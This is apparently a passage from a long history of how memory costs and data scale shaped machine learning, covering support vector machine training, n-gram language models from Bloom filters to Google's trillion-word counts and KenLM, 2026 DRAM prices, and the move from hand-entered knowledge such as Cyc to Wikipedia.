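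With 100,000 examples, the table has 100,000 × 100,000 = 10 billion entries, which take 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Because K(xᵢ, xⱼ) equals K(xⱼ, xᵢ), a programmer could store only half the table, and could halve the memory again by using less precise 4-byte numbers. That still left 20 gigabytes, five times the 4 gigabytes a 32-bit program could address.

The second table belongs to an n-gram model. A simple way to store an n-gram uses 4 bytes to identify each word and another 8 for its count or probabilities. A sequence of five words then takes 28 bytes, and a billion of them take 28 gigabytes. One collection of 126 billion tokens contained about 122 billion different sequences of one to five words, nearly one per token. Sequences repeat less often in smaller corpora, so a five-word model of Banko and Brill's billion words would probably have needed at least a billion entries.

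| Date | DRAM per gigabyte | Four gigabytes | A billion five-word sequences (28 GB) | Similarities of 100,000 examples (80 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 | $80,000 |
| May 2005 | $76 | $304 | $2,128 | $6,080 |
| April 2010 | $30 | $120 | $840 | $2,400 |

These prices are for the memory alone. In 2000 a machine with room for 80 gigabytes would have been a very large server, and a 64-megabyte PC could hold the full table only for fewer than 3,000 examples.

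Falling memory prices also helped the n-gram method more than the one that uses a similarity table. The n-gram table grows at most in proportion to the text, so after a tenfold fall in price, the same budget buys room for at least ten times as much text. The similarity table grows with the square of the number of examples, so it can hold only about three times as many examples for the same money. It also takes a long time to fill. At one microsecond per comparison, filling it takes almost three hours for 100,000 examples. For a million examples, it takes more than eleven days, and the table grows to 8 terabytes.

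### Support vector machines without the table

Decomposition avoids storing the full table in memory by changing only a few coefficients at a time. In 1998, John Platt of Microsoft Research introduced a method that changes just two. This is the minimum because the sum of all aᵢyᵢ has to stay at zero, so a change to one coefficient requires a matching change to another. Each step uses only the two rows of the table that belong to those examples. With 100,000 examples, a row takes 800 kilobytes, so each step needs 1.6 megabytes instead of the 80 gigabytes required for the full table.

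The drawback is that the program may have to recalculate a row when it needs it again thousands of steps later. Programmers reduced this work with a cache, a part of memory reserved for the most recently used rows. A 64-megabyte cache holds only 80 rows out of 100,000, but it can help a good deal because the program repeatedly uses the examples near the boundary between the classes. Often, most of the other examples end with a coefficient of zero, and the program can set them aside early. Decomposition therefore used more processor time to save memory, which made sense when a gigabyte cost $1,000.

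Text could be classified without using similarities between examples, by means of a linear support vector machine. This gives each feature, such as the presence of a particular word, a single weight, and a document's score is the sum of the weights of its words. A model with 50,000 different words takes 400 kilobytes, however many documents it is trained on. It can only separate classes with a straight boundary, but that is often enough when there are tens of thousands of features.

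The usual decomposition programs were still slow on such problems. Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University, who had written one of the most popular, SVM-light, published a faster method in 2006 in *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*. In each round the program goes through all the examples and picks out those on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. It adds these up into a single constraint, a condition that the weights should satisfy, and then finds the best weights for the constraints collected so far. Joachims proved that the number of rounds needed for a given precision doesn't depend on the number of examples, so training on twice as many documents takes about twice as long. The program stores only a small set of constraints besides the documents and weights.

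### Learning under a time limit

Stochastic gradient descent needs even less memory. The program reads one example, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on it, and goes on to the next. For a linear support vector machine, with weights w and an example x of class y, the change is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηyx if y(w · x) < 1, and otherwise w ← (1 − ηλ)w.

Here η is the step size, and λ sets how strongly the method pulls the weights towards zero. Only the weights and the current example have to be in memory, and the rest of the corpus can stay on disk because the program can read it in order.

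Statisticians had studied the general method since 1951, and the perceptron that Banko and Brill tested is closely related to it. But specialists in optimisation considered the method a poor way to find a minimum, because a single example does not reliably show how to change the weights, and the weights keep jumping around near the best values.

Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet answered this objection in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007). They divided the avoidable error of a learning program into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen kind is imperfect, estimation error because the training examples are only a sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it reaches the best weights for that sample. If examples are scarce and time is plentiful, the program may as well reduce the optimisation error to almost nothing. If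 time runs out before the examples do, it is better to stop short of the best weights and use the time to learn from more examples.

Ordinary gradient descent reads all n examples before each step. Its running time to come within ρ of the minimum grows roughly as n × log(1/ρ), while that of stochastic gradient descent grows as 1/ρ, whatever the size of n. For a million examples, ignoring constants that differ between problems, these formulas give about 7 million and 1,000 respectively when ρ = 0.001, but about 21 million and a billion when ρ = 0.000000001. Optimisation specialists were therefore right that ordinary gradient descent is faster at high precision, but a learning program gains nothing from making ρ far smaller than its estimation error.

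Bottou published timings for a task of this kind, in which a program had to recognise one category of news among 781,265 Reuters articles.

| Training method | Time (seconds) | Errors on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition (SVM-light) | 23,642 | 6.02% |
| Joachims's linear-time method | 66 | 6.03% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1.4 | 6.02% |

The comparison puts SVM-light at a disadvantage, because it had to handle kernels of every kind while the other two used shortcuts that a linear model allows. Still, every row used the same data and the same kind of model. Someone who had only SVM-light could easily have concluded from its six and a half hours that learning from millions of articles required better computers, when for linear models, at least, a better method was enough.

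### Smaller language models

Builders of n-gram models couldn't avoid storing the table so easily, because the table is the model. They first turned to pruning, which means deleting entries that matter little. The crudest rule drops every sequence that occurred only once. Under Zipf's law this removes half the entries, and usually more for longer sequences. A better rule deletes an entry if shorter sequences give nearly the same prediction. For example, if "Francisco" is as likely after "in San" as after "San", storing "in San Francisco" adds nothing to storing "San Francisco".

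Pruning reduced the memory needed to use a model but did much less to reduce the memory needed to train it. Kneser-Ney smoothing uses the number of rare sequences to decide how much probability to reserve, so the program has to count all the sequences before deleting any.

*Very Large Language Models*, a bibliography of research on machine translation, lists several other approaches from these years. In 2006 Federico and Bertoldi asked how many bits a stored probability needs, since rounding to a small set of values saves space in every entry. In 2007 Federico and Cettolo left the model on disk and loaded parts of it as needed. A translation program could also use a small model to list candidate sentences and a large one only to choose among them. Google spread its tables over many machines.

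David Talbot and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh proposed a more radical solution in two papers of 2007. They stored n-grams in a Bloom filter, a structure that doesn't contain the words at all. It begins as a long row of bits set to zero. To add an item, the program applies several different scrambling functions to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look an item up, it checks the same positions. If any of them is still zero, the item was never added. If all are one, the item is probably there, but other items may have set those bits by coincidence. With the best number of functions, the chance of such a false match is about

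0.6185^(bits per item),

so 9.6 bits per item give a false match for 1% of absent items.

A language model also needs counts. Talbot and Osborne rounded each count down on a logarithmic scale and added the sequence once for each step of the scale it had reached. If the steps are at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a sequence that occurred once needs one entry and one that occurred five times needs three. To recover the count, the program looks for the first entry, then the second, until one is missing. This is economical because most sequences are rare. Under Zipf's law half of all sequences reach the second step, a quarter the third and an eighth the fourth, so the average number of entries is

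1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

By that estimate, a billion n-grams need 2 billion entries of 9.6 bits each, or 2.4 gigabytes instead of 28. At 2005 prices, the memory would have cost about $180 rather than $2,100, and the entries might just have fit on a 32-bit machine.

In return, the model sometimes treats a sequence that never occurred as if it had. Talbot and Osborne reduced these errors by checking the shorter parts of a sequence first, since "party on Tuesday" can't have occurred in a corpus that lacks "on Tuesday".

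### Sorting on disk

Training a full Kneser-Ney model on a very large corpus remained difficult until Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, moved nearly all the work to disk. They wrote that existing methods needed either a lot of memory or many machines, so people had used less data or simpler smoothing. They cited a 2012 translation contest as an example of the former and Google's system as an example of the latter. Their account is direct evidence that memory still influenced researchers' choices years after its price fell steeply in the 2000s.

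Training is hard because the program constantly has to bring related n-grams together. To find how likely "Tuesday" is after "party on", it has to add up the counts of everything that followed "party on", and those entries may be anywhere in the table. Heafield and colleagues avoided slow disk lookups by sorting the table so that related entries were next to each other.

The program first counts the corpus's n-grams in memory. Whenever the memory is full, it writes the counts to disk as a sorted block, and it later merges the blocks. It then sorts the n-grams by their last words, which groups those with the same ending and shows how many different words come before each ending, the number that Kneser-Ney smoothing uses. Next it sorts them by context, which puts everything that followed "party on" in one place, so that a single pass gives the total. It sorts and reads through the data one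 last time to combine the estimates for long and short n-grams. As the corpus grows, only the list of distinct words needs more memory.

Heafield and colleagues used this method to train an unpruned five-word model on 126 billion tokens of web text in 2.8 days, on one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory. On a smaller corpus of 302 million tokens, their program used 7.7% of the memory that the standard toolkit, SRILM, needed. They had limited their program to 3.5 gigabytes, which implies that SRILM needed about 45 gigabytes.

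The smaller test makes it doubtful that memory prices alone had held language models back. Goodman's largest experiments in 2001 used about as much text, 284 million words, and 3.5 gigabytes of memory then cost a few thousand dollars. Sorting on disk was decades old, and Heafield and colleagues build partly on a 1983 paper about merging duplicate records. A 2007 Microsoft toolkit already counted n-grams in a similar way, although it left some of the calculation until the model was in use. The job would have taken much longer on the slower processors and disks of 2001, but language modelling also lacked software that used cheap disk space in place of expensive memory.

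A translation program looks up n-grams in an unpredictable order, so the finished model had to be in DRAM. Heafield and colleagues rounded its values to 10 bits and compressed it, but it still took 643 gigabytes, and they ran it on a machine with a terabyte of memory. The model improved translations into English from Czech, French and Spanish by 0.8 points each on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The best comparable systems, which had used 7 billion tokens of English, scored between 27 and 33. The gain was consistent but small, given that the model used eighteen times as much text.

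### The methods that lasted

Stochastic gradient descent was most successful after memory became cheap. Engineers use refined forms of it to train neural networks, including the language models of the 2020s. It saved processor time as well as memory, and it allowed training on collections that grew faster than computing power. Bottou and Bousquet's argument also became more relevant, because web text was so plentiful that computing time usually ran out before the text did.

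People who use kernel methods still rely on decomposition. The support vector machine in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, uses it with a default cache of only 200 megabytes. Kernel methods became less common for large problems, partly because cheaper memory did not reduce the number of comparisons they require.

Bloom-filter language models fell out of use, along with other large n-gram models, when neural networks began to predict words better. Developers still store numbers with fewer bits, because a large neural network is also mostly a table of numbers that has to fit in memory. They have also used Heafield's software to filter web pages for the corpora on which they train neural models.

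Most of the methods that survived were useful for more than one reason. A method that only saved memory was useful only while memory was scarce and people wanted the model it was used with.

### Memory prices in 2026

Memory became expensive again in 2025. A 32-gigabyte set that sold for $90 that July, or $2.81 per gigabyte, cost $459 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026). In August 2026 the going rate for 32 gigabytes was $379, or about $12 per gigabyte. In late November, *DDR5 RAM prices are brutal right now* (Clark, 2026) recommended six sets of that size because each cost less than $500. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory to hold the table of 10 billion similarities would cost $1,200, up from $225 in July 2025.

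TechSpot reported in August that a chart by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire showed memory prices back at their 2007 level. The retail prices given here put 2026 closer to 2010, and after inflation memory is cheaper in 2026 than it was in 2010. Contract prices are closer to Lemire's comparison. According to Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), one gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of chip, reached a record average of $27.50 in October 2026, compared with $2.90 in June 2016.

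The cause is demand from AI data centres. The processors that run large neural networks use a special kind of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. The three remaining large memory makers produce it from the same silicon wafers as ordinary memory, and they can process only a fixed number of wafers at a time. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes up more than three times as much of that capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory (Willison, 2026). High-bandwidth memory's share of the wafers was 2% until recently and was expected to reach 20% by the end of 2026.

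The boom consists mainly of higher prices. Counterpoint, a research firm cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments had risen by only about 4%, so the average price was about four and a half times as high. For the largest buyers, memory is again a major part of what a computer costs. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce estimates that DRAM and flash storage together will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

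Fortune (2026) describes a cycle, repeated over 60 years, in which manufacturers expand quickly while memory is expensive and a crash follows. Willison is less hopeful that prices will fall, arguing that the surviving companies watched their rivals go under and learned to build too little capacity rather than too much. On November 18 TrendForce forecast that prices would rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, with smaller quarterly rises in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded, the 2027 forecasts would leave prices 8% to 31% higher by the end of that year.

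## Web-scale text inside search companies, 2004 to 2009

A search company copies the web using a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the text of every page it reaches. The company then needs thousands of machines to index that text. By 2004 Google and a few rivals therefore had the text and the computers for a very large language model, and the search business had paid for both. University researchers could read the same pages, but few had copied more than a small part of them.

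*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how other researchers found out what web-scale text made possible. Franz Och, who had co-invented several key methods of statistical translation, joined Google in 2004 and published nothing new until an invited talk at a 2005 workshop. His main slide plotted translation quality against the amount of training text. Quality rose at every step, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. One of the paper's authors attended the talk and remembers the audience being visibly shaken.

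### A language model for two trillion words

Statistical translation splits the task in two. To translate an Arabic sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The translation model supplies P(f | e), the probability of f as a translation of e, and can learn it only from texts that exist in both languages. Any English text can be used to train the language model, which supplies P(e), the probability that somebody would write e in English. A copy of the web therefore gave the language model almost unlimited material but did little to relieve the shortage of translated text.

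Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained language models on up to 2 trillion tokens, some 2,000 times as much text as Banko and Brill had used. The models had up to 300 billion n-grams. In its profile of co-author Jeffrey Dean, Google Research calls them 300-billion-parameter models, but that number isn't comparable with the size of a neural network, because an entry in a table of n-gram counts affects only predictions about its own few words, while a parameter in a neural network can affect nearly all predictions.

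No ordinary machine could hold so many counts. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain how they divided the work using MapReduce, Google's system for running one job on many machines. Suppose that three machines hold one short text each:

- a rose
- is a rose
- a rose is a rose

In the map step, each machine lists the words in its own text, so the third machine lists "a" twice, "rose" twice and "is" once. In the reduce step, one machine collects all the entries for a given word, such as "a", and adds them up, while other machines do the same for other words. The totals are four for "a", four for "rose" and two for "is". The same procedure counts longer sequences of words.

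Brants and colleagues assigned word sequences to machines by their first two words. Calculating how often "is" follows "a rose" requires the counts of both "a rose is" and "a rose", and this method stored both on the same machine. Assigning sequences by the first word alone would have overloaded the machine that held those starting with "the".

Kneser-Ney smoothing was hard to calculate in this way, because it combines entries that are on many different machines. Brants and colleagues therefore proposed a cruder method, which they called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence occurred in the corpus, its score is simply the fraction of times that the last word followed the others. If it didn't, the program drops the first word, applies a penalty and tries again. For a word w after a context c, where f is the number of occurrences,

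S(w | c) = f(c w) / f(c) if f(c w) > 0, and otherwise S(w | c) = 0.4 × S(w | c′).

Here c′ is the context without its first word. When no context is left, the score is the count of w divided by the number of words in the corpus.

To score the word "is" after "is a rose" in the three texts above, the program first looks for "is a rose is". That sequence never occurs, so the program drops the first "is" and looks for "a rose is", which occurs once. Since "a rose" occurs four times, the score is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. To score the word "a" in the same place, the program has to drop all three words of context. Since "a" makes up 4 of the 10 words, its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 4/10, or about 0.026.

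These scores are not probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. The text ends after both occurrences of "is a rose", so the end of the text already scores 1, and the other possible continuations add to that. Kneser-Ney smoothing keeps the total at exactly 1, which takes a good deal of extra calculation. A translation program only has to rank candidate sentences, so it doesn't need the total to be 1. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the corpus grew. That makes sense, because the two methods differ mainly in how they treat rare and missing sequences, which come up less often when there is more text.

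The finished model was also spread over many machines, and a request to another machine takes much longer than a look-up in local memory. In *Distributed Language Models*, Brants and Xu (2009) describe a translation program that sends requests in batches. They also used approximate tables, related to Talbot and Osborne's Bloom filters, that needed only about 3 bytes per n-gram. At that rate, the largest model, which they put at 400 billion n-grams, would take 1.2 terabytes of DRAM. The memory alone would have cost about $84,000 at November 2007 prices.

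### Whether the gains ran out

Brants and Xu report nearly constant improvements in translation with each doubling of the training text, even at 2 trillion tokens. The IBM estimate that Rosenfeld reported in 2000 was that models of word triples would level off after a few billion words. That estimate was badly wrong as advice on whether to collect more text, but it may still be correct about triples, because Google used longer sequences, which need more text before their counts stabilize. Google also judged its models by translation quality, while the estimate was about the language models themselves.

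Other evidence suggested that three-word sequences were no longer the natural limit. The blog post *Using Google as Language Model* (2006) describes an attempt to estimate the probability of word sequences from their Google hit counts. Going from three words to four improved the predictions about as much as going from two to three, but a fifth word added little.

A later experiment covers the range of the IBM estimate. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen gave an English-to-Spanish translation system an extra language model trained on increasing amounts of Spanish web text. They reported the amounts in lines, which the table converts to tokens using their Spanish text's average of about 18 tokens per line.

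| Spanish web text (billions of tokens, approximate) | BLEU on 2012 test | BLEU on 2013 test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 0.9 | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 1.8 | 36.5 | 31.5 |
| 3.6 | 36.6 | 31.8 |
| 7.1 | 37.0 | 31.8 |
| 14 | 37.3 | 31.8 |
| 23 | 37.7 | 32.0 |

More than half of the total gain on the 2012 test came after the first 3.6 billion tokens, compared with less than a fifth on the 2013 test. Buck and colleagues warn that the web text may contain some test sentences, which would inflate the larger models' scores. The 2012 sentences had presumably been online for longer, so the flatter 2013 curve may be closer to the true one.

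When each doubling of the text brings the same gain, going from one to two trillion tokens improves translations no more than going from one to two billion, but it takes a thousand times as much additional text. Saphra and colleagues note that further progress by this route meant paying for twice the hardware or waiting until hardware was twice as good. They also think the big jump of 2005 was possible only because researchers had ignored the growth of computing power for too long. AltaVista's index already held enough text for a smaller jump in 2001. To that extent, progress in the early 2000s was limited because researchers did not yet believe that so much text would help.

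### The counts that Google released

In August 2006, *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that Google had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words from public web pages and would publish the n-gram counts, so that groups with small computers could work on the same scale. The Linguistic Data Consortium released the counts that September as *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1*, with 24 gigabytes of compressed files on six DVDs.

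To keep the release to that size, Google left out every sequence that occurred fewer than 40 times. It also replaced every word that occurred fewer than 200 times with a marker for unknown words. Under Zipf's law, a cut-off of 40 should remove 97.5% of distinct sequences, because only one in 40 occurs at least 40 times. The actual loss was probably greater. In 2014 Buck and colleagues published a model trained on a similar amount of English web text with no cut-off.

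| Length of sequence | Google's release (millions) | Model without a cut-off (millions) | Google's number as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 14 | 2,640 | 0.5% |
| 2 words | 315 | 15,298 | 2.1% |
| 3 words | 977 | 61,859 | 1.6% |
| 4 words | 1,314 | 156,775 | 0.8% |
| 5 words | 1,176 | 263,690 | 0.4% |

The comparison is rough because the two groups collected and cleaned their text differently. Still, outsiders seem to have received well under 1% of the five-word sequences in Google's corpus.

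Some language programs needed only a small amount of data. In *Natural Language Corpus Data*, Norvig (2009) published short programs, including a spelling corrector, that run on lists of the most common third of a million words and quarter of a million word pairs. The two lists take up about 10 megabytes. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* describes reordering a translation system's candidate sentences using n-grams from up to a trillion words of web text, together with two models of sentence structure. The combination raised BLEU scores by up to 1.6 points, but the share due to the web counts is unknown.

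Building a standard language model from the release was harder, because Kneser-Ney smoothing relies on the rare sequences that Google had removed. Yuret (2008), in *Smoothing a Tera-word Language Model*, devised a formula that could handle the missing counts. A model using it had 31% lower perplexity on the Brown Corpus than a straightforward Kneser-Ney model built from the same counts. A researcher who had applied only the best-known method would therefore have greatly underestimated how useful the data was.

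The counts also don't show which pages the phrases came from. In the sample that Franz and Brants printed, "ceramics company" is followed by a full stop 92 times and by an exclamation mark 4,432 times. Perhaps one advertisement appeared on thousands of pages, but nobody outside Google could look up the sentences to check. According to Buck and colleagues, Google had not removed duplicates from this corpus, so standard phrases such as copyright notices have unreasonably high counts. One contributor to a 2007 discussion on the Corpora mailing list, *amount of text on the web*, had assumed that Google would have taken removing duplicates seriously. Google later made a cleaner version but shared it with only a few researchers.

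Without the sentences, outsiders could not parse the text, study anything longer than five words, or train a different kind of model on it. The release gave them the results of one method at Google's scale, but no way to test whether another method would have done better.

### The case for data

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, turned this experience into a general argument in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). Its title comes from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why short formulas describe nature so well. The three argued that human behaviour has no such formulas, and pointed out that even an incomplete, informal grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages. In Pereira's summary, researchers should "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories" and make use of data instead.

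People translate documents because somebody needs the translation, and programs can learn from the results, but people mark parts of speech only when they are paid to. Halevy and colleagues therefore recommended tasks that people already perform in large numbers, even if the records are full of mistakes. A trillion words of unfiltered web text contain spelling errors and broken sentences, but also far more examples of rare usage than the carefully edited Brown Corpus.

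*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* recommended learning from unlabelled text and using models that keep all the data rather than summarise it in a fixed set of numbers. An n-gram table is a model of the first kind because it grows with the corpus. The article also argued that labelling the meaning of web pages by hand was too expensive.

This drew an angry reply from the blog Stefano's Linotype, one of several reactions that The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) collected. In the passage that SmartData Collective reprinted, the blogger objected that the article treated structure and statistics as opposed to each other, when Google itself depended on structure. Its search engine uses links, which are machine-readable markup that somebody put on the page. This is a fair criticism of the article's tone, but it weakens the argument less, because people add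 links to help their readers, not to train programs, and so links are also data that people produce anyway.

### The trouble with hit counts

Many researchers who wanted more than the published counts relied on search engine hit counts. Adam Kilgarriff, a corpus linguist who ran a dictionary software company, warned against basing science on them. Pomikálek, Rychlý and Kilgarriff list the reasons in *Scaling to Billion-plus Word Corpora*. Google counted pages rather than occurrences, and its counts could change from one hour to the next. It couldn't search for a word only as a verb, or for all its forms at once. It showed at most 1,000 results, blocked people who searched too much, and could change its methods without notice.

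A comparison with a corpus of 5.5 billion words shows how misleading Google's hit counts could be. For "heavy", "hedge" and "hedonism", they were about 1,000 to 1,300 times the corpus counts. For the verb "hector", they were 23,000 times the corpus count, probably because Hector is also a name.

The objection applies to outsiders' use of the search page, not to Google's own language models, which were built from the stored text. The 2006 release also avoided some of the problems because it counted occurrences and its numbers did not change. Pomikálek and colleagues accepted that a search engine was the only option for anything too rare to appear in several billion words.

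### Easy gains and harder linguistics

Kenneth Church, who had helped lead the turn to statistics around 1990, made a broader complaint in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011). He recalled that he and his colleagues had taken up large corpora because the data had become available and simple methods brought easy gains. Twenty years later, he thought the easy gains were running out and students no longer learned why an earlier generation had turned away from such methods. One reason was Noam Chomsky's argument that short word sequences can't capture relations between distant words. In "The roses that my neighbour planted behind the garage last spring are dying", the verb is "are" because its subject is "roses", but a model of five-word sequences has to predict it from the four preceding words, "the garage last spring".

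According to Saphra and colleagues, researchers often used linguistic structure to improve translation systems that had little training data, and Google tested the promising methods on its own much larger collections. Google's statistical system was nevertheless still a table of phrases when it was retired, and the work on syntax and semantics had produced no lasting inventions. So it is hard to argue that the field missed better translation because it neglected linguistics. Church was right that n-grams would not be enough, but they were replaced by neural networks, which learn from the text itself how to use distant words. The failure of particular systems doesn't settle his separate complaint about what students were taught.

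The case for data is weakest for languages with hardly any text, as Saphra and colleagues also describe. Google's new system at first translated only between Arabic and English because other pairs lacked enough translated text. Researchers then spent years gathering more from parliaments, Bibles and paid volunteers, but as of 2023 machine translation was still impossible for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages.

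### How universities caught up

Meanwhile, linguists were crawling the web themselves. Marco Baroni and colleagues built corpora of nearly 2 billion words each for German, Italian and English and gave other researchers the full text. Another group reached 10 billion words. Pomikálek and colleagues had built BiWeC, the 5.5-billion-word corpus they used for their comparison, and planned to expand it to 20 billion words. They began with 9 billion tokens and discarded any document if more than half of it duplicated other text.

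Pomikálek and colleagues estimated that building a very large corpus took a few person-months on cheap hardware, though they had to rewrite their search software because many programs could not count beyond about 2 billion. If a small team could collect several billion words in a few months, lack of text alone doesn't explain why Google's models were hundreds of times larger than anyone else's. Universities also lacked the machines and software to train such a model and look up probabilities in it. By January 2009 Hadoop, a free counterpart to MapReduce, was available, and Lin, Bahety and colleagues (2009), at the University of Maryland, were working on ways for Hadoop programs to look up language-model probabilities quickly.

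Microsoft took another approach in 2010 and opened a web service that returned the probability of a phrase, in English only. When Buck and colleagues used it to choose between candidate translations, they sent so many requests that it went down several times.

Companies led the rankings for translation into English until 2013. Saphra and colleagues recount that a university group won convincingly that year on modest hardware. The group used KenLM, language-modelling software that includes Heafield's method of sorting on disk. That year, *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) also gave researchers a free corpus for comparing their models. Its creators chose a size that anyone could handle, although a billion words had been an extraordinary amount in 2001.

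Web-scale text became available to everyone through Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that publishes copies of the web. Buck and colleagues used its crawls from 2012 and 2013, the largest of which had 3.8 billion pages. Two thirds of the text was English, and about 80% of that was duplicate lines. The line "Add to" occurred 1.4 billion times and "Unblock User" 712 million times. Removing the duplicates left 975 billion tokens, which they used to build a five-word model with full Kneser-Ney smoothing. It contained 500 billion n-grams and took up 5.6 terabytes. *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM* adds that the model was built on a single machine, and that the text was comparable in size to Google's in 2007 before duplicates were removed. Google had considered such a model too computationally demanding.

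This was nine years after Och's talk, and anyone could download the counts and the models. Adding the models to strong translation systems raised BLEU by 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on the languages. On English news, the new model had a perplexity of 58, against 93 for a combination of all the smaller, cleaner corpora that a 2014 translation contest allowed. On French news, where the crawl supplied only 49 billion tokens, the cleaner corpora did better, with a perplexity of 61 against 66.

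## Online knowledge, from hand-entered facts to Wikipedia, 2000 to 2011

A table of n-gram counts can show that "Beijing" often follows "in", but it doesn't record that Beijing is a city in Asia. Programs that answered questions needed such facts, and in the 1980s hardly any source held them in a form a machine could use. Engineers had to interview experts and type in what they learned as rules, a difficulty known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named it in *CYC* as one of two problems that held back such programs, along with brittleness, the tendency to fail on any problem the builders had not foreseen.

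### Facts entered by hand

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. They wanted to give a program the common sense that an encyclopedia leaves out because its readers already have it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

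Lenat chose hand entry because he thought a program needed knowledge before it could read, yet had to read to gather knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases, but that a program could settle them easily if it knew a little about police and demonstrators. About a million handwritten statements were supposed to give Cyc enough knowledge to collect more by itself from the mid-1990s.

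Cyc had a million statements by 1995, after about 100 person-years of work. Hiltzik (2001), in *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, reported 1.4 million statements, 500 person-years and $50 million. That is about $36 per statement and 2,800 statements per person-year. Together, the two reports imply that output fell from 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 to about 1,000 afterwards. This exaggerates the slowdown, because the staff also built software and Lenat preferred one general rule to many particular ones. A single rule that most professions exclude each other replaced a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons". Even so, Cyc was clearly not yet gathering knowledge in bulk.

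In April 2002 Lenat predicted that Cyc would contain 100 million facts within five years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Firm aims to ‘computerize’ common sense* (2002). At the average rate up to 2001, that would have taken some 36,000 person-years, so his forecast depended on a much faster way of adding facts. As of 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million.

Cyc could not always find a fact that was in its collection. Hiltzik describes a session in which Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, asked whether people can run and how big the Earth is, and the program got stuck searching. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, later said it had fixed the fault. It also reported that Cyc outscored a dozen other systems combined in a 1998 Pentagon test that required each system to encode 300 pages of material and then answer questions about it.

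### Help from the public

Open Mind Common Sense, which began at MIT in 2000, asked volunteers on the web to supply commonsense facts. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) reports about 400,000 entries from 8,000 people, an average of about 50 each. The site might show two sentences, "Bob had a cold" and "Bob went to the doctor", and ask for anything a reader would take for granted. Other pages had blanks to fill in, such as "A hammer is for ___".

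Volunteers wrote in English, since few would have learned Cyc's formal language. This made entering facts easy, but the program then had to interpret the sentences. Singh's demonstration turned the search query "My cat is sick" into "call a veterinarian" using seven facts and eight rules, all supplied for the example. About a third of the entries matched none of the roughly 90 sentence patterns the project had identified.

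The statements also varied in quality. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) cites an early evaluation in which judges classed 47% of them as general knowledge, such as "Dew is wet", and 16% as specific facts, such as Eritrea being part of Africa. The paper proposed collecting common sense from ordinary web pages instead, and treating their authors as unintentional volunteers.

### The growth of Wikipedia

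Wikipedia, which opened in January 2001, also relied on volunteers, but they wrote for human readers. *Four billion words and a few numbers* (AmericanLemming, 2021) gives the English edition's word counts, and Wikipedia publishes its article counts.

| January | Articles | Words (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | 19,700 | 4.8 |
| 2003 | 96,500 | 32.1 |
| 2004 | 188,800 | 61.4 |
| 2005 | 438,500 | 127 |
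| 2006 | 895,000 | 353 |
| 2007 | 1,560,000 | 709 |
| 2008 | 2,153,000 | 1,082 |
| 2009 | 2,679,000 | 1,437 |
| 2010 | 3,144,000 | 1,798 |

During 2003, Wikipedia passed 44 million words, the length of Encyclopaedia Britannica in 2006. Encyclopedias were already available on computers, and by 2002 researchers had trained a program on Grolier's. Wikipedia was much larger, and anyone could download all of it for free and publish the results. Its editors had linked the articles to one another, sorted them into categories and put many basic facts into standard boxes.

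### Articles as concepts

*Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2007), by Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Shaul Markovitch of the Technion in Israel, introduced a way to measure how closely two words or texts are related. The method, explicit semantic analysis, treats each Wikipedia article as a concept and the article's text as a sample of the words that go with it, so a program can use the encyclopedia without understanding it.

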